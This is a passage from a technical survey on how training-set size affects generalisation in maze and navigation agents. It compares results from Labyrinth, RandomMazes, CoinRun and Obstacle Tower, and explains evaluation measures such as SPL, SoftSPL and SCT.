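| 1 | Random | Fixed | 7.68 | 3.50 |
| 1 | Random | Random | 8.16 | 4.05 |
| 10 | Fixed | Fixed | 8.18 | 4.20 |
| 10 | Fixed | Random | 8.01 | 4.07 |
| 10 | Random | Fixed | 8.31 | 4.34 |
| 10 | Random | Random | 8.34 | 4.29 |

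Harries and colleagues stress that adding maps gave the largest improvement, which is true when averaged over the other settings. But one map with random starts and random keys did almost as well as ten maps with everything else fixed. A random start makes the agent handle parts of the map that a fixed route would miss, so a single map can provide many different problems. With ten maps, the other kinds of randomness added at most 0.16 keys, well within the variation between runs.

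The agents had little room to improve on the 10×10 maps, where they already found more than eight of the nine keys. On the 20×20 maps they found fewer than half. Training on more than ten maps, or on larger ones, might have helped there, but the experiment included neither.

The algorithm that learned most reliably on one fixed map did worst on new maps, while the least reliable one did best. Harries and colleagues suggest that a fast learner settles on a solution before it has seen much of the map. Their explanation is only a plausible guess, because the comparison included just four algorithms.

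### More than 20,000 mazes

Cobbe and colleagues came to a very different number in RandomMazes, the 2D game in which the agent sees a patch of 9×9 cells from above. Each maze is a square of between 3 and 25 cells a side, and the agent has 500 moves to reach the goal. They trained agents for 256 million steps on sets ranging from 1,000 mazes to 256,000. Since the only reward is a fixed amount for reaching the goal, the scores are in effect success rates:

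| Training mazes | Training score | Score on new mazes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.1 | 68.1 | 24.0 |
| 4,000 | 92.9 | 77.8 | 15.1 |
| 16,000 | 99.2 | 87.5 | 11.7 |
| 32,000 | 98.6 | 93.1 | 5.5 |
| 64,000 | 98.6 | 97.7 | 0.9 |
| 128,000 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 0.0 |

Cobbe and colleagues report a sizeable gap even at 20,000 mazes, and the gap disappears only at about 128,000. Each fourfold increase in the number of training mazes, up to 64,000, adds roughly ten points to the score on new mazes. An improvement of that size between 256 and 1,024 mazes would have been hard to miss in Labyrinth, so the two experiments disagree.

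The number of training levels needed also depends on the agent's network. In CoinRun, a 2D game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to a coin, Cobbe and colleagues compared an older image-processing network with the deeper one from IMPALA. With 100 training levels, both scored about 67 on new levels. With 4,000, the older network scored 78.4 and the deeper one 95.9. The deeper network did slightly better with 2,000 levels than the older one did with unlimited levels.

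Researchers also raised scores on new levels without adding training levels. With 500 CoinRun levels, they did this by penalising large weights in the network and by covering random parts of the image with coloured rectangles. Making the agent's actions more random during training helped even more. These changes make it harder for the agent to rely on exact details of a level.

In a third game, CoinRun-Platforms, more levels raised scores even after the gap between training and test scores had almost closed, so the gap alone is not enough to decide how many levels to use. The agent has to collect several coins spread over a larger level, and its network has a memory, as in RandomMazes. With 6,400 training levels, agents scored 11.7 in training and 11.4 on new levels. With an unlimited supply, they scored about 16 on both. Cobbe and colleagues think that a larger set of levels works as a natural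 curriculum, giving agents more chances to learn skills that help in harder levels. If they are right, adding levels can help an agent learn the game itself, even when there are already enough levels to stop it from memorising them.

### Why the numbers disagree

In these experiments, adding training mazes stopped helping at about 100, about 256 and about 128,000 mazes. The experiments differ in many ways, and nobody varied these one at a time, so any explanation for the different figures rests partly on judgement.

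Maze size accounts for some of the difference. With 256 training mazes at every size, the gap in Labyrinth grew from 0.3 points at 7×7 to about 5 in the larger mazes. But the mazes in RandomMazes are smaller than their dimensions suggest. Walls fill whole cells, so a maze 25 cells wide has only 12 or 13 open squares along a side, with walls between them, and many of the mazes are much smaller.

How much room the mazes leave for mistakes probably matters more. Beeching and colleagues removed 40% of the walls in Labyrinth, which left many routes to the exit, while Kruskal's algorithm leaves exactly one in RandomMazes. In the largest RandomMazes, walking into every dead end and back would take more than the 500 moves allowed. An agent can do well in Labyrinth with decent general habits, which are easy to learn from a few hundred mazes. In RandomMazes it also has to keep track of where it has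 been, so an agent that hasn't learned to do this has much more to gain from memorising the training mazes.

The view from above may also make mazes easier to memorise. A patch of 9×9 cells is nearly enough to identify a maze, whereas one corridor in Doom looks much like another. Cobbe and colleagues found similar overfitting with smaller images, but a smaller image of the same patch can still show every wall, so this result doesn't rule out the explanation.

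What an agent can observe affects how much it has to learn. Zhao and Wong (2024), in *Learning to Navigate in Mazes with Novel Layouts using Abstract Top-down Maps*, trained agents on only 20 DeepMind Lab mazes of 13×13 cells. Instead of camera images, the agents received a map with the start and goal marked, along with their exact position and speed. In a test of long routes in 20 new mazes, the researchers also supplied intermediate goals every five cells. The best agent reached the far corner in 16 of the 20 mazes. A simpler agent with the same information reached it in 9, and one without the map or goal reached it in none. Without the intermediate goals, success fell as the goal got further away or the maze got larger. The result shows that useful generalisation can start from a very small training set when the agent doesn't have to discover the layout. It doesn't establish that 20 mazes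 were enough to get the best out of this method, because Zhao and Wong didn't vary the number of training mazes.

Recurrent memory alone can't explain why 20,000 mazes are too few. The agents in Labyrinth and RandomMazes had it, but so did those in CoinRun-Platforms, where the gap had nearly closed by 6,400 levels. Memory could still play a part, since an agent needs it both to recognise an old maze and to explore a new one.

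A better memory doesn't necessarily remove the gap between training and new mazes either. In *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer*, Schmied, Paischer and colleagues (2024) trained agents on recorded attempts at 100 mazes of 15×15 cells and tested them on 20 new ones. The agents sensed the distance to nearby walls and had to visit up to three goals in order. Each agent made 30 consecutive attempts at the same maze, so it could learn from earlier ones. Only the agent that could search a store of its past attempts improved over the 30. Even so, its average reward was 0.4 in new mazes, compared with 0.65 in training mazes. Schmied and colleagues suspect that harder environments need more variety in training but leave open how much.

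Training length was similar in Labyrinth and RandomMazes, at 200 million observations and 256 million steps. Within each experiment, however, agents with more mazes spent less time in each, which complicates the comparison. In RandomMazes, agents with 1,000 mazes visited each at least 512 times, while those with 128,000 visited each at least four times. The gap between training and new mazes may have narrowed partly because the agents had no time to memorise, and a much longer run might widen it again. Even then, the score of 99 on new mazes would remain a real achievement.

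Finally, the researchers were not all measuring the same thing. Dhiman and colleagues found that test reward stopped rising, so more mazes no longer improved the agents' searching, but the latency ratio showed that the agents still had more to learn. A designer who looks only at reward could stop at 100 mazes without noticing that the agents made no use of a map. Designers still have to choose a number, and Obstacle Tower, released in 2019, came with 100 training seeds.

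### Curves from 2025 and 2026

Adding training layouts can worsen performance in the layouts an agent trained on, if the agent and its training otherwise stay the same. In *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize*, a 2025 comparison of learning by reward and learning by imitation, agents trained on four scenes did better in unseen scenes than agents trained on one, but worse on both trained and new routes within the training scenes. The paper's explanation is that similar starting points and goals can require different routes in different scenes, which confuses the agent's memory. The training score of Cobbe and colleagues' older network also fell in CoinRun, from 99 with 100 levels to 89 with 16,000.

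A much larger experiment separates the two uses of memory that a success rate runs together. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, trained networks to predict the next image as an agent moves through a generated 3D maze. One training set had 128 mazes and another had 32,000, with 320 million images in each. The researchers scored the predictions by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is measured in decibels and is higher when the predicted image is closer to the real one. The columns below give the score after the network has seen 1, 100 or 10,000 images of the test maze:

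| Training mazes | Test mazes | 1 image | 100 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | Seen in training | 18.5 | 23.3 | 26.0 |
| 128 | New | 17.5 | 21.0 | 21.5 |
| 32,000 | Seen in training | 16.8 | 23.1 | 25.1 |
| 32,000 | New | 16.4 | 23.2 | 24.7 |

After 10,000 images, the network trained on 128 mazes was 4.5 decibels worse in new mazes than in old ones, which corresponds to nearly three times the squared error. For the network trained on 32,000, the difference was 0.4. Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing environment recognition, in which the network works out which of its training mazes it is in, from environment learning, in which it builds up knowledge of the current maze from what it has just seen. In simplified form, they derive these limits on the error after T observations:

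recognition error ≤ a/√T + m

learning error ≤ c/√T

Here *a* grows with the number of training mazes, *c* grows with the complexity of the environment, and *m* is the mismatch between the current maze and the most similar training maze. During training, *m* is close to zero because the current maze is one of the training mazes. Recognition then has the lower limit if there are few training mazes, and learning has the lower limit if there are enough to make *a* larger than *c*. In a new maze, *m* does not approach zero, however long the network looks around. The limits depend on simplifying assumptions and are not the errors themselves, but the experimental results are consistent with them. When the researchers shuffled some of the earlier images, performance fell more for the network trained on 32,000 mazes, as expected if it relied on those images.

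Training on many mazes was not enough by itself. Wang and colleagues also trained a network on 32,000 mazes in short sequences of 100 images, keeping the total number of images the same. After 10,000 images of a new maze, it reached only 20.3 decibels, less than the network trained on 128 mazes in long sequences. This suggests that Dhiman and colleagues' agents, which showed no map use after training on 1,000 mazes, may have needed many more mazes, longer episodes, or both. The evidence is indirect, since a network that predicts images well doesn't necessarily find exits.

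Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026) report the most informative recent curve for success rates, from tests on real streets, in *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*. They trained small pavement robots to imitate people who had steered such robots over the internet. The full dataset covered 161 locations in 35 countries. They trained 21 versions of the robot's policy on different numbers of locations and hours, then tested them in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana, with no training data from within 95 km of the test sites. Each trial covered 30 to 90 metres and counted as a success if the robot came within 10 metres of the end without a person having to rescue it.

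Collecting more than about two hours of data per location made almost no difference. Adding locations helped, and the benefit had not levelled off at 64. The failure rate was proportional to the number of locations raised to the power −0.229, so each doubling removed about 15% of the failures. At that rate, halving the failures takes about 20 times as many locations. The curve was not perfectly smooth, as one set of eight locations produced robots that spun in endless circles at the Kenyan site, which Suomela and colleagues attributed to uneven data quality.

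Failures in RandomMazes did not follow such a law, so a designer who trained on a few small sets and used it to calculate how many layouts to generate would have got the wrong answer. The failure rate on new mazes fell by 19% and 14% in the first two doublings from 1,000 training mazes, much as on the pavements. It then fell by about a quarter in each of the next two doublings, by 45% in the one after that, and by more than 60% in each of the last two, up to 128,000 mazes. A power law through the scores at 1,000 and 4,000 mazes predicts a failure rate of about 9% at 128,000, but the actual rate was 0.9%.

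## From 2018: Defining success and path efficiency

Suomela and colleagues counted a trip by their pavement robots as a success if the robot came within 10 metres of the end of the route. With a limit of 1 metre, some of the same trips would probably have counted as failures. A success rate also depends on whether researchers measure that distance in a straight line or along a route the agent could take, how much time they allow, and whether the agent must signal that it has arrived.

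Success in a maze can depend on whether distance is measured in a straight line or along the walking path. If success in the earlier nine-cell maze meant stopping within one cell of the exit in a straight line, an agent could succeed without making any of the seven moves.

### Stopping at the goal

In 2018 a working group from universities and companies tried to agree on common rules for evaluation, because researchers were using many incompatible ones. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) set out its recommendations in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*. The first is to give the agent an action, DONE, that it uses to end the episode and declare that it has arrived. The episode is a failure if the agent is too far from the goal when it uses DONE, or if it never uses it, even if it passed right by the goal earlier. The group wanted to rule out agents that stumble on the goal without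 recognising it.

Anderson and colleagues also recommended measuring distance along the shortest walkable route, with a default limit of twice the agent's body width. For a simulated agent 20 centimetres wide, that limit is 40 centimetres.

Labyrinth has no such action. An agent succeeds by reaching the exit, so it can't fail by walking past it. That is reasonable for an exit, since reaching it means leaving the maze. It makes less sense for a task such as finding a chair, because a household robot needs to be able to tell when it has found one.

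### Scoring the route as well as the result

As the main measure, the group proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL:

SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of test episodes, and Sᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeds in episode i and 0 if it fails. The shortest route from start to goal has length ℓᵢ, and the agent travels a distance pᵢ. A successful agent scores 1 for the episode if it takes the shortest route and 0.5 if it travels twice as far. The "max" keeps the score from going above 1 when the agent stops slightly short of the goal but within the limit. SPL compares every route with the best possible one, whereas the latency ratio compares an agent's later searches with its own first one.

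A third measure, oracle success, counts an episode if the agent came close enough to the goal at any time, whether or not it stopped there. The table scores two invented agents on the same five episodes by all three measures:

| Episode | Shortest route | Agent X | X's score | Agent Y | Y's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m | Stops at the goal after 25 m | 0.40 | Stops at the goal after 10 m | 1.00 |
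| 2 | 12 m | Stops at the goal after 40 m | 0.30 | Stops at the goal after 15 m | 0.80 |
| 3 | 20 m | Stops at the goal after 40 m | 0.50 | Stops at the goal after 25 m | 0.80 |
| 4 | 8 m | Stops at the goal after 20 m | 0.40 | Passes the goal, stops elsewhere | 0 |
| 5 | 30 m | Never gets near the goal | 0 | Passes the goal, never stops | 0 |
| **Success rate** | | | **80%** | | **60%** |
| **SPL** | | | **0.32** | | **0.52** |
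| **Oracle success** | | | **80%** | | **100%** |

X has a higher success rate than Y, but Y has higher SPL and oracle success. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) treats a large gap between oracle success and success as a sign that an agent has trouble learning when to stop. Y's gap is 40 points. If touching the goal had ended the episode, as it might in a maze, Y would have beaten X on all three measures.

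Real agents can also rank differently by success rate and by SPL. *Hydra-Nav*, by Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), is a model that searches scanned buildings for an object such as a television. The researchers trained one version on the shortest routes to the target and another on routes that first visited two other places. The version trained to explore found its target in 72.9% of episodes, compared with 47.5% for the other, but its SPL was slightly lower (0.277 versus 0.287).

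Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average efficiency of the successful episodes alone, which was 0.38 for the version that explored and 0.60 for the one that didn't. The second version may have scored higher because many of its successes were easy, rather than because it was better at finding short routes. Wang, Fang and colleagues think it did well when the target was close by. A fairer comparison of routes would use only the episodes in which both versions succeeded.

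A good SPL is also hard to define. *DD-PPO* (2019) points out that an agent without a map can score 1 only by matching a planner that has the map, with no wrong turns and no exploring. Anderson and colleagues expected 0.5 to be a good level in a reasonably complex new environment, and suggested testing people on each dataset to set a more reliable standard.

That expectation was soon out of date for one task. Datta, Maksymets and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents*, report that the best agents already reached given coordinates 99.6% of the time by nearly the shortest routes if they had a perfect position sensor. Searching for an object is different because the agent doesn't know where to go. The final version of Hydra-Nav succeeded in 84.8% of its searches on the same test but had an SPL of only 0.411.

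### What the agent knew beforehand

In the nine-cell maze, the agent that explored would score 0.78 because it detoured into the dead end, and the one that had memorised the route would score 1. So a high SPL may come from good searching or from having seen the maze before, and a reader can tell which only from the details of the experiment.

This makes another of the working group's recommendations especially important for mazes. Anderson and colleagues asked researchers to report how much experience an agent has of a test environment before the test begins, and described three regimes:

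- **No prior exploration.** The agent has never been in the environment, as with Labyrinth's held-out mazes.
- **Pre-recorded exploration.** The agent gets a recording of someone else's walk through the environment. Savinov and colleagues' Doom agents had one lasting about five minutes.
- **Time-limited exploration by the agent.** The agent may look around for itself until it has travelled a set distance, such as 500 or 1,000 metres. Researchers can then plot its performance against the distance allowed.

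Many earlier agents fit none of these, since they had trained in the test environment for the equivalent of days or weeks. The group accepted that researchers might have good reasons for this, as long as they documented it.

Even one earlier visit to a scene can improve an agent's results. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *SuperNav-1.5*, in which a pretrained model keeps notes on a reusable map. They sent it back into scenes it had already searched, from new starting points. Using its notes raised its success rate from 78% to 82% and its SPL from 0.436 to 0.502. Both sets of results are useful, but only those without notes should be compared with results from agents that are new to a building.

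### Known problems with SPL

Two members of the 2018 group joined another group that drew up rules for the task of finding objects by category. In *ObjectNav Revisited*, Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020) kept SPL as the task's measure but listed several problems with it that they thought specialists knew about but other readers might not.

SPL gives every failed episode a score of 0, whether the agent walks 30 metres and stops a centimetre outside the distance limit for success or never moves at all.

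This also makes the average unstable. Suppose an agent follows almost the same path in every episode, with an efficiency of 0.8, and a little wheel slip determines whether it stops just inside the limit or just outside. Its score then jumps between 0.8 and 0. If r is the efficiency and q is the chance of stopping inside the limit, the variance of the score for one episode is r²q(1 − q), which is largest when half the episodes succeed. Researchers therefore need many episodes to get a reliable average. A plain success rate has the same problem because it uses the same all-or-nothing success condition.

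Turning on the spot doesn't lower an agent's SPL, because SPL measures efficiency only by distance. An agent can spin through a full circle at every junction and still get a perfect score. Batra and colleagues see some merit in ignoring turns, since distance doesn't depend on how a particular robot moves and so allows comparisons between robots.

A detour of a given length also lowers SPL more on a short route than on a long one. A 2-metre detour reduces the score to 0.67 if the shortest route is 4 metres, but only to 0.91 if it is 20 metres. Batra and colleagues therefore advise against comparing SPL between datasets, or parts of a dataset, whose shortest routes differ much in length. The same caution applies to mazes of different sizes.

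Longer routes also tend to be harder, which can outweigh the extra leniency. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested agents in *NavVerse*, a simulator with both buildings and streets, and divided the episodes into thirds by route length. When searching for objects, their most successful agent found 21.1% of targets on the shortest routes and 1.8% on the longest, and its SPL fell from about 0.05 to 0.002. An average over all routes therefore depends heavily on the mix of route lengths. Researchers working with the same dataset can avoid this problem by using the same starts and goals, and the 2018 group published fixed sets of them for several simulators.

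The measured distance can be wrong. In DeepMind Lab and several other simulators, an agent that walks into a wall slides along it by default, as in a video game. If the software measures the step as a straight line from the agent's old position to its new one, that line may cut through the wall. Batra and colleagues describe how trained agents exploit sliding to take routes that would be impossible for a robot, whose bump sensors make it stop. They turned sliding off for the 2020 contest in Habitat, a simulator of scanned buildings.

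The success condition also needed more work, since an object takes up space and may be out of sight. Batra and colleagues required the agent to stop at a place it could physically occupy, within about 1 metre of the object's surface and with the object in view. They measured the distance in a straight line, contrary to the 2018 advice, but the visibility condition rules out most cases where a wall is in between.

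Two contests that year applied the last condition differently. Habitat required only that the agent could have seen the object by turning or tilting its camera, while RoboTHOR, which also used real rooms, required the object to be in the camera's view. An agent that stopped beside a chair but faced away from it could succeed in Habitat and fail in RoboTHOR.

### Credit for getting close

Datta and colleagues dealt with near misses by replacing success with progress. For each episode,

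SoftSPL = (1 − d_T / d_init) × ℓ / max(p, ℓ),

where d_init is the distance to the goal at the start and d_T the distance at the end. An agent that covers 90% of the distance by an efficient route scores about 0.9, wherever the limit lies.

SoftSPL was developed for agents that have to reach given coordinates without a position sensor. One such agent succeeded in only 9.9% of episodes but had a SoftSPL of 0.726, compared with 0.865 for an agent with perfect position information. The first agent could evidently move through a building quite well but couldn't detect exactly when it had arrived. *Realistic PointGoal Navigation via Auxiliary Losses and Information Bottleneck* (2021) likewise uses SPL mainly to judge how well an agent keeps track of its position, and SoftSPL to judge how well it navigates.

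The agent's success rate was low partly because it had to stop within 20 centimetres of the goal. It ended up 1.57 metres away on average and, since distances can't be negative, at most 53% of episodes could have ended 3 metres or more from the goal. With a 3-metre limit, which is common in research on following written directions, the same agent would have succeeded at least 47% of the time.

SoftSPL is better used as a diagnostic than as a main result, because an agent can score above 0.7 while failing nine times out of ten. Its definition also varies. Datta and colleagues give a negative score to an agent that ends up further from the goal than it started. Wu and colleagues set such scores to zero and measure progress by straight-line distance, so in a maze their version could give a lot of credit to an agent on the wrong side of a wall.

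### Time instead of distance

Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, replied to the objection about turning. Their measure, SCT, has the same form as SPL but uses time. For one episode,

SCT = S × T / max(C, T),

where C is the time the agent took and T is the shortest time in which a robot with its abilities could have reached the goal. The distinction matters because the shortest route often hugs corners. A robot that has to halt before each turn may follow it slowly, while one that can steer as it drives may get there sooner by a wider curve.

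Calculating T takes more than a map, so Yokoyama and colleagues wrote a planning program that tries random positions in the open space and joins them with arcs the robot could drive at its top speeds. The program gradually finds faster routes, which makes T a close estimate. The agent never sees these routes.

They then compared an agent that turned only on the spot with one that could also drive curves. Both had the same top speeds. In simulation they used only the episodes that all six agents in the experiment had completed, so that differences in success rate could not affect the result. They also ran both agents on a real robot in an apartment, with three runs on each of two routes. The scores are out of 100:

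| Test | Agent | SCT | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Turns on the spot | 71.8 | 94.9 |
| Simulation | Drives curves | 93.7 | 91.6 |
| Real apartment | Turns on the spot | 37.4 | 91.1 |
| Real apartment | Drives curves | 57.0 | 89.2 |

On both routes, the agents rank in opposite orders by time and by path length. In the apartment, the agent that drove in curves took 48 seconds on average and the other took 74, although the curved paths were slightly longer, at 7.0 metres compared with 6.8. Twelve runs is a small sample, but the curved paths were much faster on both routes.

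The choice of measure can also influence training. *DD-PPO* had made SPL part of the reward, and many researchers also reward each step that shortens the shortest remaining route to the goal. When Yokoyama and colleagues gradually removed this second reward, the curve-driving agent in the table improved its SCT over all episodes from 82.2 to 88.9, and its success rate also rose.

SCT counts the time an agent spends turning and pausing, but success is still binary, so a near miss scores zero and averages remain unstable. Researchers also have to know the robot's speeds and run a planner for every episode. Counting actions is simpler for an agent that moves in fixed steps, as in most of the mazes so far. *ADAPT* (2026), which trains agents to find the source of a sound in dark factories, reports both SPL and success weighted by number of actions.

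### What papers report in 2026

Success rate and SPL are still the usual pair of measures. *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026) calls them standard for finding objects, and *NavTrust* (2026) uses both to compare agents that look for objects with agents that follow directions. In *OdorSpaces* (2026), where the agent must follow a smell to its source and choose to stop there, SPL is the main measure, much as the 2018 group recommended.

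Papers still use the same two names under different conditions. *FSUNav* (2026) requires an agent to stop within 1 metre of the target, and *Answering Without Arriving* (2026) requires it to stop within 1.5 metres. The limit is 2 metres in a straight line in *EvoNav-Bench* (2026) and typically 3 metres along the shortest path in *P3Nav* (2026). A success rate of 60% in one of these papers could easily reflect better navigation than 70% in another.

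Time limits differ just as much. *Answering Without Arriving* sets the step limit at three times the length of the reference route, while Wu and colleagues allow 300 seconds for any route. When Guo and colleagues tested SuperNav-1.5 on 120 episodes, it succeeded in 78.3% with a limit of 500 steps and 80.0% with a limit of an hour, a difference of two episodes. An agent that finds goals by wandering would probably gain more from the extra time.

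Some researchers also count attempts differently. *Learning to Visually Navigate in Photorealistic Environments Without any Supervision* (2020) gives the agent a new goal each time it reaches one, until 1,000 steps have passed. The success rate is the share of goals reached, so an agent that reaches nine goals and runs out of steps on the tenth scores 90%.

The newer measures mostly cover time and money, which SPL leaves out. Many agents now use large pretrained models that can take a long time to decide on a move, so *F2A-ObjectNav* adds task time and the price of calls to the model. Wang, Fang and colleagues weight success by total operating time, including the model's reasoning time. One stage of training raised Hydra-Nav's success rate from 39.8% to 72.9% but hardly improved this time-based score, which they attribute to the model reasoning at fixed intervals, even in simple situations.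 Hydra-Nav's SPL also barely rose, from 0.260 to 0.277, so long routes were probably part of the reason.

Wu and colleagues record collisions and also sort failures by type, which can be more useful than another average when success is rare. Two of their agents found almost none of the objects they looked for outdoors. One stopped at the wrong place in 95% of its failures, while the other ran out of time in 95% of its failures.

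## 2019 to 2020: Obstacle Tower and its three levels of generalisation

Success rate and SPL suit episodes with a single goal, but Obstacle Tower, a game that the software company Unity released in February 2019, has a long series of goals. An agent's score is the number of floors it completes before it dies or runs out of time. *Obstacle Tower* (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) proposed three ways to test an agent: in the tower where it trained, in new towers, and in new towers that also look different.

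### Keys, blocks and a timer

The agent starts on floor 0 and has to reach the stairs at the far end of each floor. It receives a third-person image of 168×168 pixels, the number of keys it holds and the time left. At each step it chooses one of 54 combinations of moving forward or backward, moving left or right, turning the camera and jumping. The episode ends if it falls into a pit, touches an enemy or runs out of time. Finishing a floor or collecting a blue orb adds time.

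The obstacles appear in a set order. Pleines, Jitsev and colleagues (2020) explain in *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations* that the first five floors have no special puzzles. From floor 5 the agent has to find keys for locked doors, and from floor 10 it also has to push a block to a marked spot. An agent that can do everything except use a key will therefore score 5. The score is a count of floors rather than a success rate, and a score of 20 is not simply twice as good as 10 because later floors add new tasks.

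Obstacle Tower has a sparse and a dense reward. The sparse reward is 1 point for each completed floor. The dense reward adds 0.1 whenever the agent opens a door, solves a puzzle or picks up a key.

### Building one floor

The generator sets the order of the tasks before it places any rooms. It starts with a diagram of two linked rooms, the start and the exit, and enlarges it using a graph grammar. This is a set of rules that each replace a small part of the diagram with a bigger one. An earlier workshop paper, *The Obstacle Tower*, by Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, describes eight such rules. Every room in the diagram has an access level, the number of locks or puzzles the agent must get past to enter. A "recipe" lists the rules to apply and lets some of them repeat at random. Recipes for higher floors produce more complicated diagrams.

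A small invented floor might develop like this, with access levels in brackets:

1. The diagram begins as Start (0) → Exit (0).
2. One rule adds a key and a lock. The start now leads to two rooms, Key (0) and Lock (1), and the exit moves behind the lock and becomes Exit (1).
3. Another rule puts an ordinary room on the way to the key, so that branch becomes Start (0) → Normal (0) → Key (0).
4. A simpler set of rules, a shape grammar, places the rooms on a grid one at a time. Each goes next to an earlier room with the same access level, except that the lock room goes next to the room that leads to it. The generator then fits the locked door and turns all other connections into solid wall. If the rooms don't fit, it starts again.

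```
+--------+--------+--------+
|  Key   |  Lock     Exit  |
+--    --+--####--+--------+
| Normal   Start  |
+--------+--------+
```

The hashes mark the locked door. The exit is only two rooms from the start, but the agent has to go left and up for the key and then come back, so reaching the exit takes six moves between rooms. An opening in the wall between the key room and the lock room would let the agent bypass the lock, which the access levels are meant to prevent.

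Next, the generator fills each room from a template, a grid of 3×3, 4×4 or 5×5 characters. A character can stand for a particular item, such as the key, or for a category from which the generator draws an item at random, so a few templates produce many different rooms. Finally, it sets the direction, strength and colour of the light and selects a visual theme, which determines the textures and the shapes of objects. The current version's five themes are Ancient, Moorish, Industrial, Modern and Future. By default, the first ten floors are always Ancient.

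The seed fixes the whole tower, but some platforms and enemies move at random, so two attempts at the same tower can still differ.

### The three tests

Juliani and colleagues set out the tests as follows:

| Name | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No generalisation | One fixed tower | The same tower, with five random seeds for the agent |
| Weak generalisation | 100 towers | Five held-out towers, each tested five times |
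| Strong generalisation | 100 towers, without one visual theme | Held-out towers in the missing theme, with the same number of tests |

Weak generalisation tests an agent on the same distribution it was trained on, and strong generalisation changes only the theme. The rules for arranging rooms stay the same, so an agent could pass the strong test and still fail in a tower with a different kind of floor plan.

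The instruction to test each tower five times is ambiguous. Juliani and colleagues ask for different random seeds for the agent and give its initial weights as an example, which implies five training runs. Later researchers usually trained one agent and gave it several attempts. Five attempts by one agent show how much scores vary by chance between attempts, but not how much they would vary between training runs.

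A hundred training towers also contain more variety than a hundred mazes, at least for an agent that can climb. With 25 floors each, as in the first version, they have 2,500 floors in all, but an agent that always gets stuck on floor 5 sees only 600 of them.

### People and agents in the first version

Fifteen Unity employees volunteered to play version 1.0, with their first five minutes counting as training. These are the average numbers of floors they completed:

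| Condition | First five minutes | Test | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tower | 15.2 | 15.2 | 22 |
| New towers | 12.3 | 15.6 | 21 |
| New towers in a new theme | 12.0 | 9.3 | 20 |

People did as well in new towers as in a familiar one, and those in the second row were still improving when the test began. The new theme, Industrial, seems to have lowered their scores by about six floors, a baseline for the agents in the strong test. The group was small, though, and scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.8 floors in the first five minutes.

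For the agents, Juliani and colleagues chose two standard learning algorithms. PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, learns from what the current policy has just done and limits how much each update can change it. Rainbow learns from a large store of past steps, including many from earlier versions of its policy. Both trained for 20 million steps with the dense reward, since they had learned very little with the sparse one. Their averages were:

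| Test | PPO, one training tower | PPO, 100 towers | Rainbow, one training tower | Rainbow, 100 towers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No generalisation | 5.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| Weak generalisation | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| Strong generalisation | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Rainbow always completed seven floors of the one tower it had trained in, but averaged one floor in new towers. Juliani and colleagues think it had memorised the way to the keys and locked doors. It must have memorised the easier floors too, because in new towers it failed well before the first locked door. The fixed tower may also have been a little easier than the five new ones, but this probably explains only a small part of the six-floor fall, because the Rainbow agent trained in 100 towers scored only 1.4 floors more in the fixed tower than in the new ones.

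The second Rainbow agent did worse than the first in the fixed tower but much better in new ones, which is the usual benefit of varied training. PPO didn't benefit in this way. It hardly learned to climb when trained on 100 towers, so the small gap between its scores of 1.0 and 0.8 is not a sign of good generalisation.

No agent averaged a full floor in the strong-generalisation test. Rainbow, trained on 100 towers, scored about a quarter of what it had in the weak-generalisation test, while human players scored about 60% of what they had. Juliani and colleagues conclude that these methods are very brittle when the images change.

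### Why the agents stopped at floor 5

The agents trained on 100 towers never learned to deal with locked doors. Juliani and colleagues suggest that these agents lacked the long-term memory to keep track of which doors were locked. This is plausible, since an agent that forgets a door has to find it again after picking up the key, but later agents got past floor 5 without such memory.

One of them was a version of the agent that Booth built for a public contest and described in *PPO Dash* (2019). It completed an average of 9.2 floors in towers it hadn't trained in, and adding a memory raised this to 10.0. Pleines and colleagues' network received only the current image and the two before it, and sometimes completed all ten floors they gave it. It usually found the key by wandering through every room it could enter, often trying the same locked door several times on the way. Sometimes it walked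 past a key in plain view. Memory would have shortened this search, but the agent could manage without it.

The original agents may not have been trained for long enough. Pleines and colleagues' agent reached floor 5 during the first 10,000 of its 50,000 updates, then made no progress for roughly the next 10,000 before improving again. Booth trained for 200 million steps, ten times as many as Juliani and colleagues.

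Booth also changed a good deal else. The agent had 8 actions to choose from instead of 54, and it earned 1 point instead of 0.1 for a key, a door or a puzzle, with a bonus for finishing a floor quickly and a penalty for running out of time. To find out which changes mattered, Booth compared four of them separately, with three training runs of 10 million steps for each:

| Change to standard PPO | Average floors |
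|---|---|
| None | 1.21 |
| Fewer actions | 4.49 |
| Training settings from another 3D maze | 1.94 |
| Fewer past images | 1.24 |
| Memory | 1.11 |

Only the smaller action set clearly helped. Booth considers the other results inconclusive because the runs were too short. That explanation is especially likely for memory, since an agent that averages about one floor has not yet reached a locked door.

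Rainbow generalised better than PPO at first, and Juliani and colleagues suggested this was because its replay buffer gave it more varied experience. PPO Dash later beat Rainbow easily after longer training, and the top three entries in the Obstacle Tower contest all used forms of PPO.

### The Obstacle Tower Challenge

Unity ran the contest in two rounds between February and July 2019. Entrants could train on 100 public towers. They then submitted the trained agent with its code, and the organisers ran it in a special copy of the game with five towers missing from the public version. Unity kept the game's source code closed until the contest ended so nobody could reverse-engineer the test.

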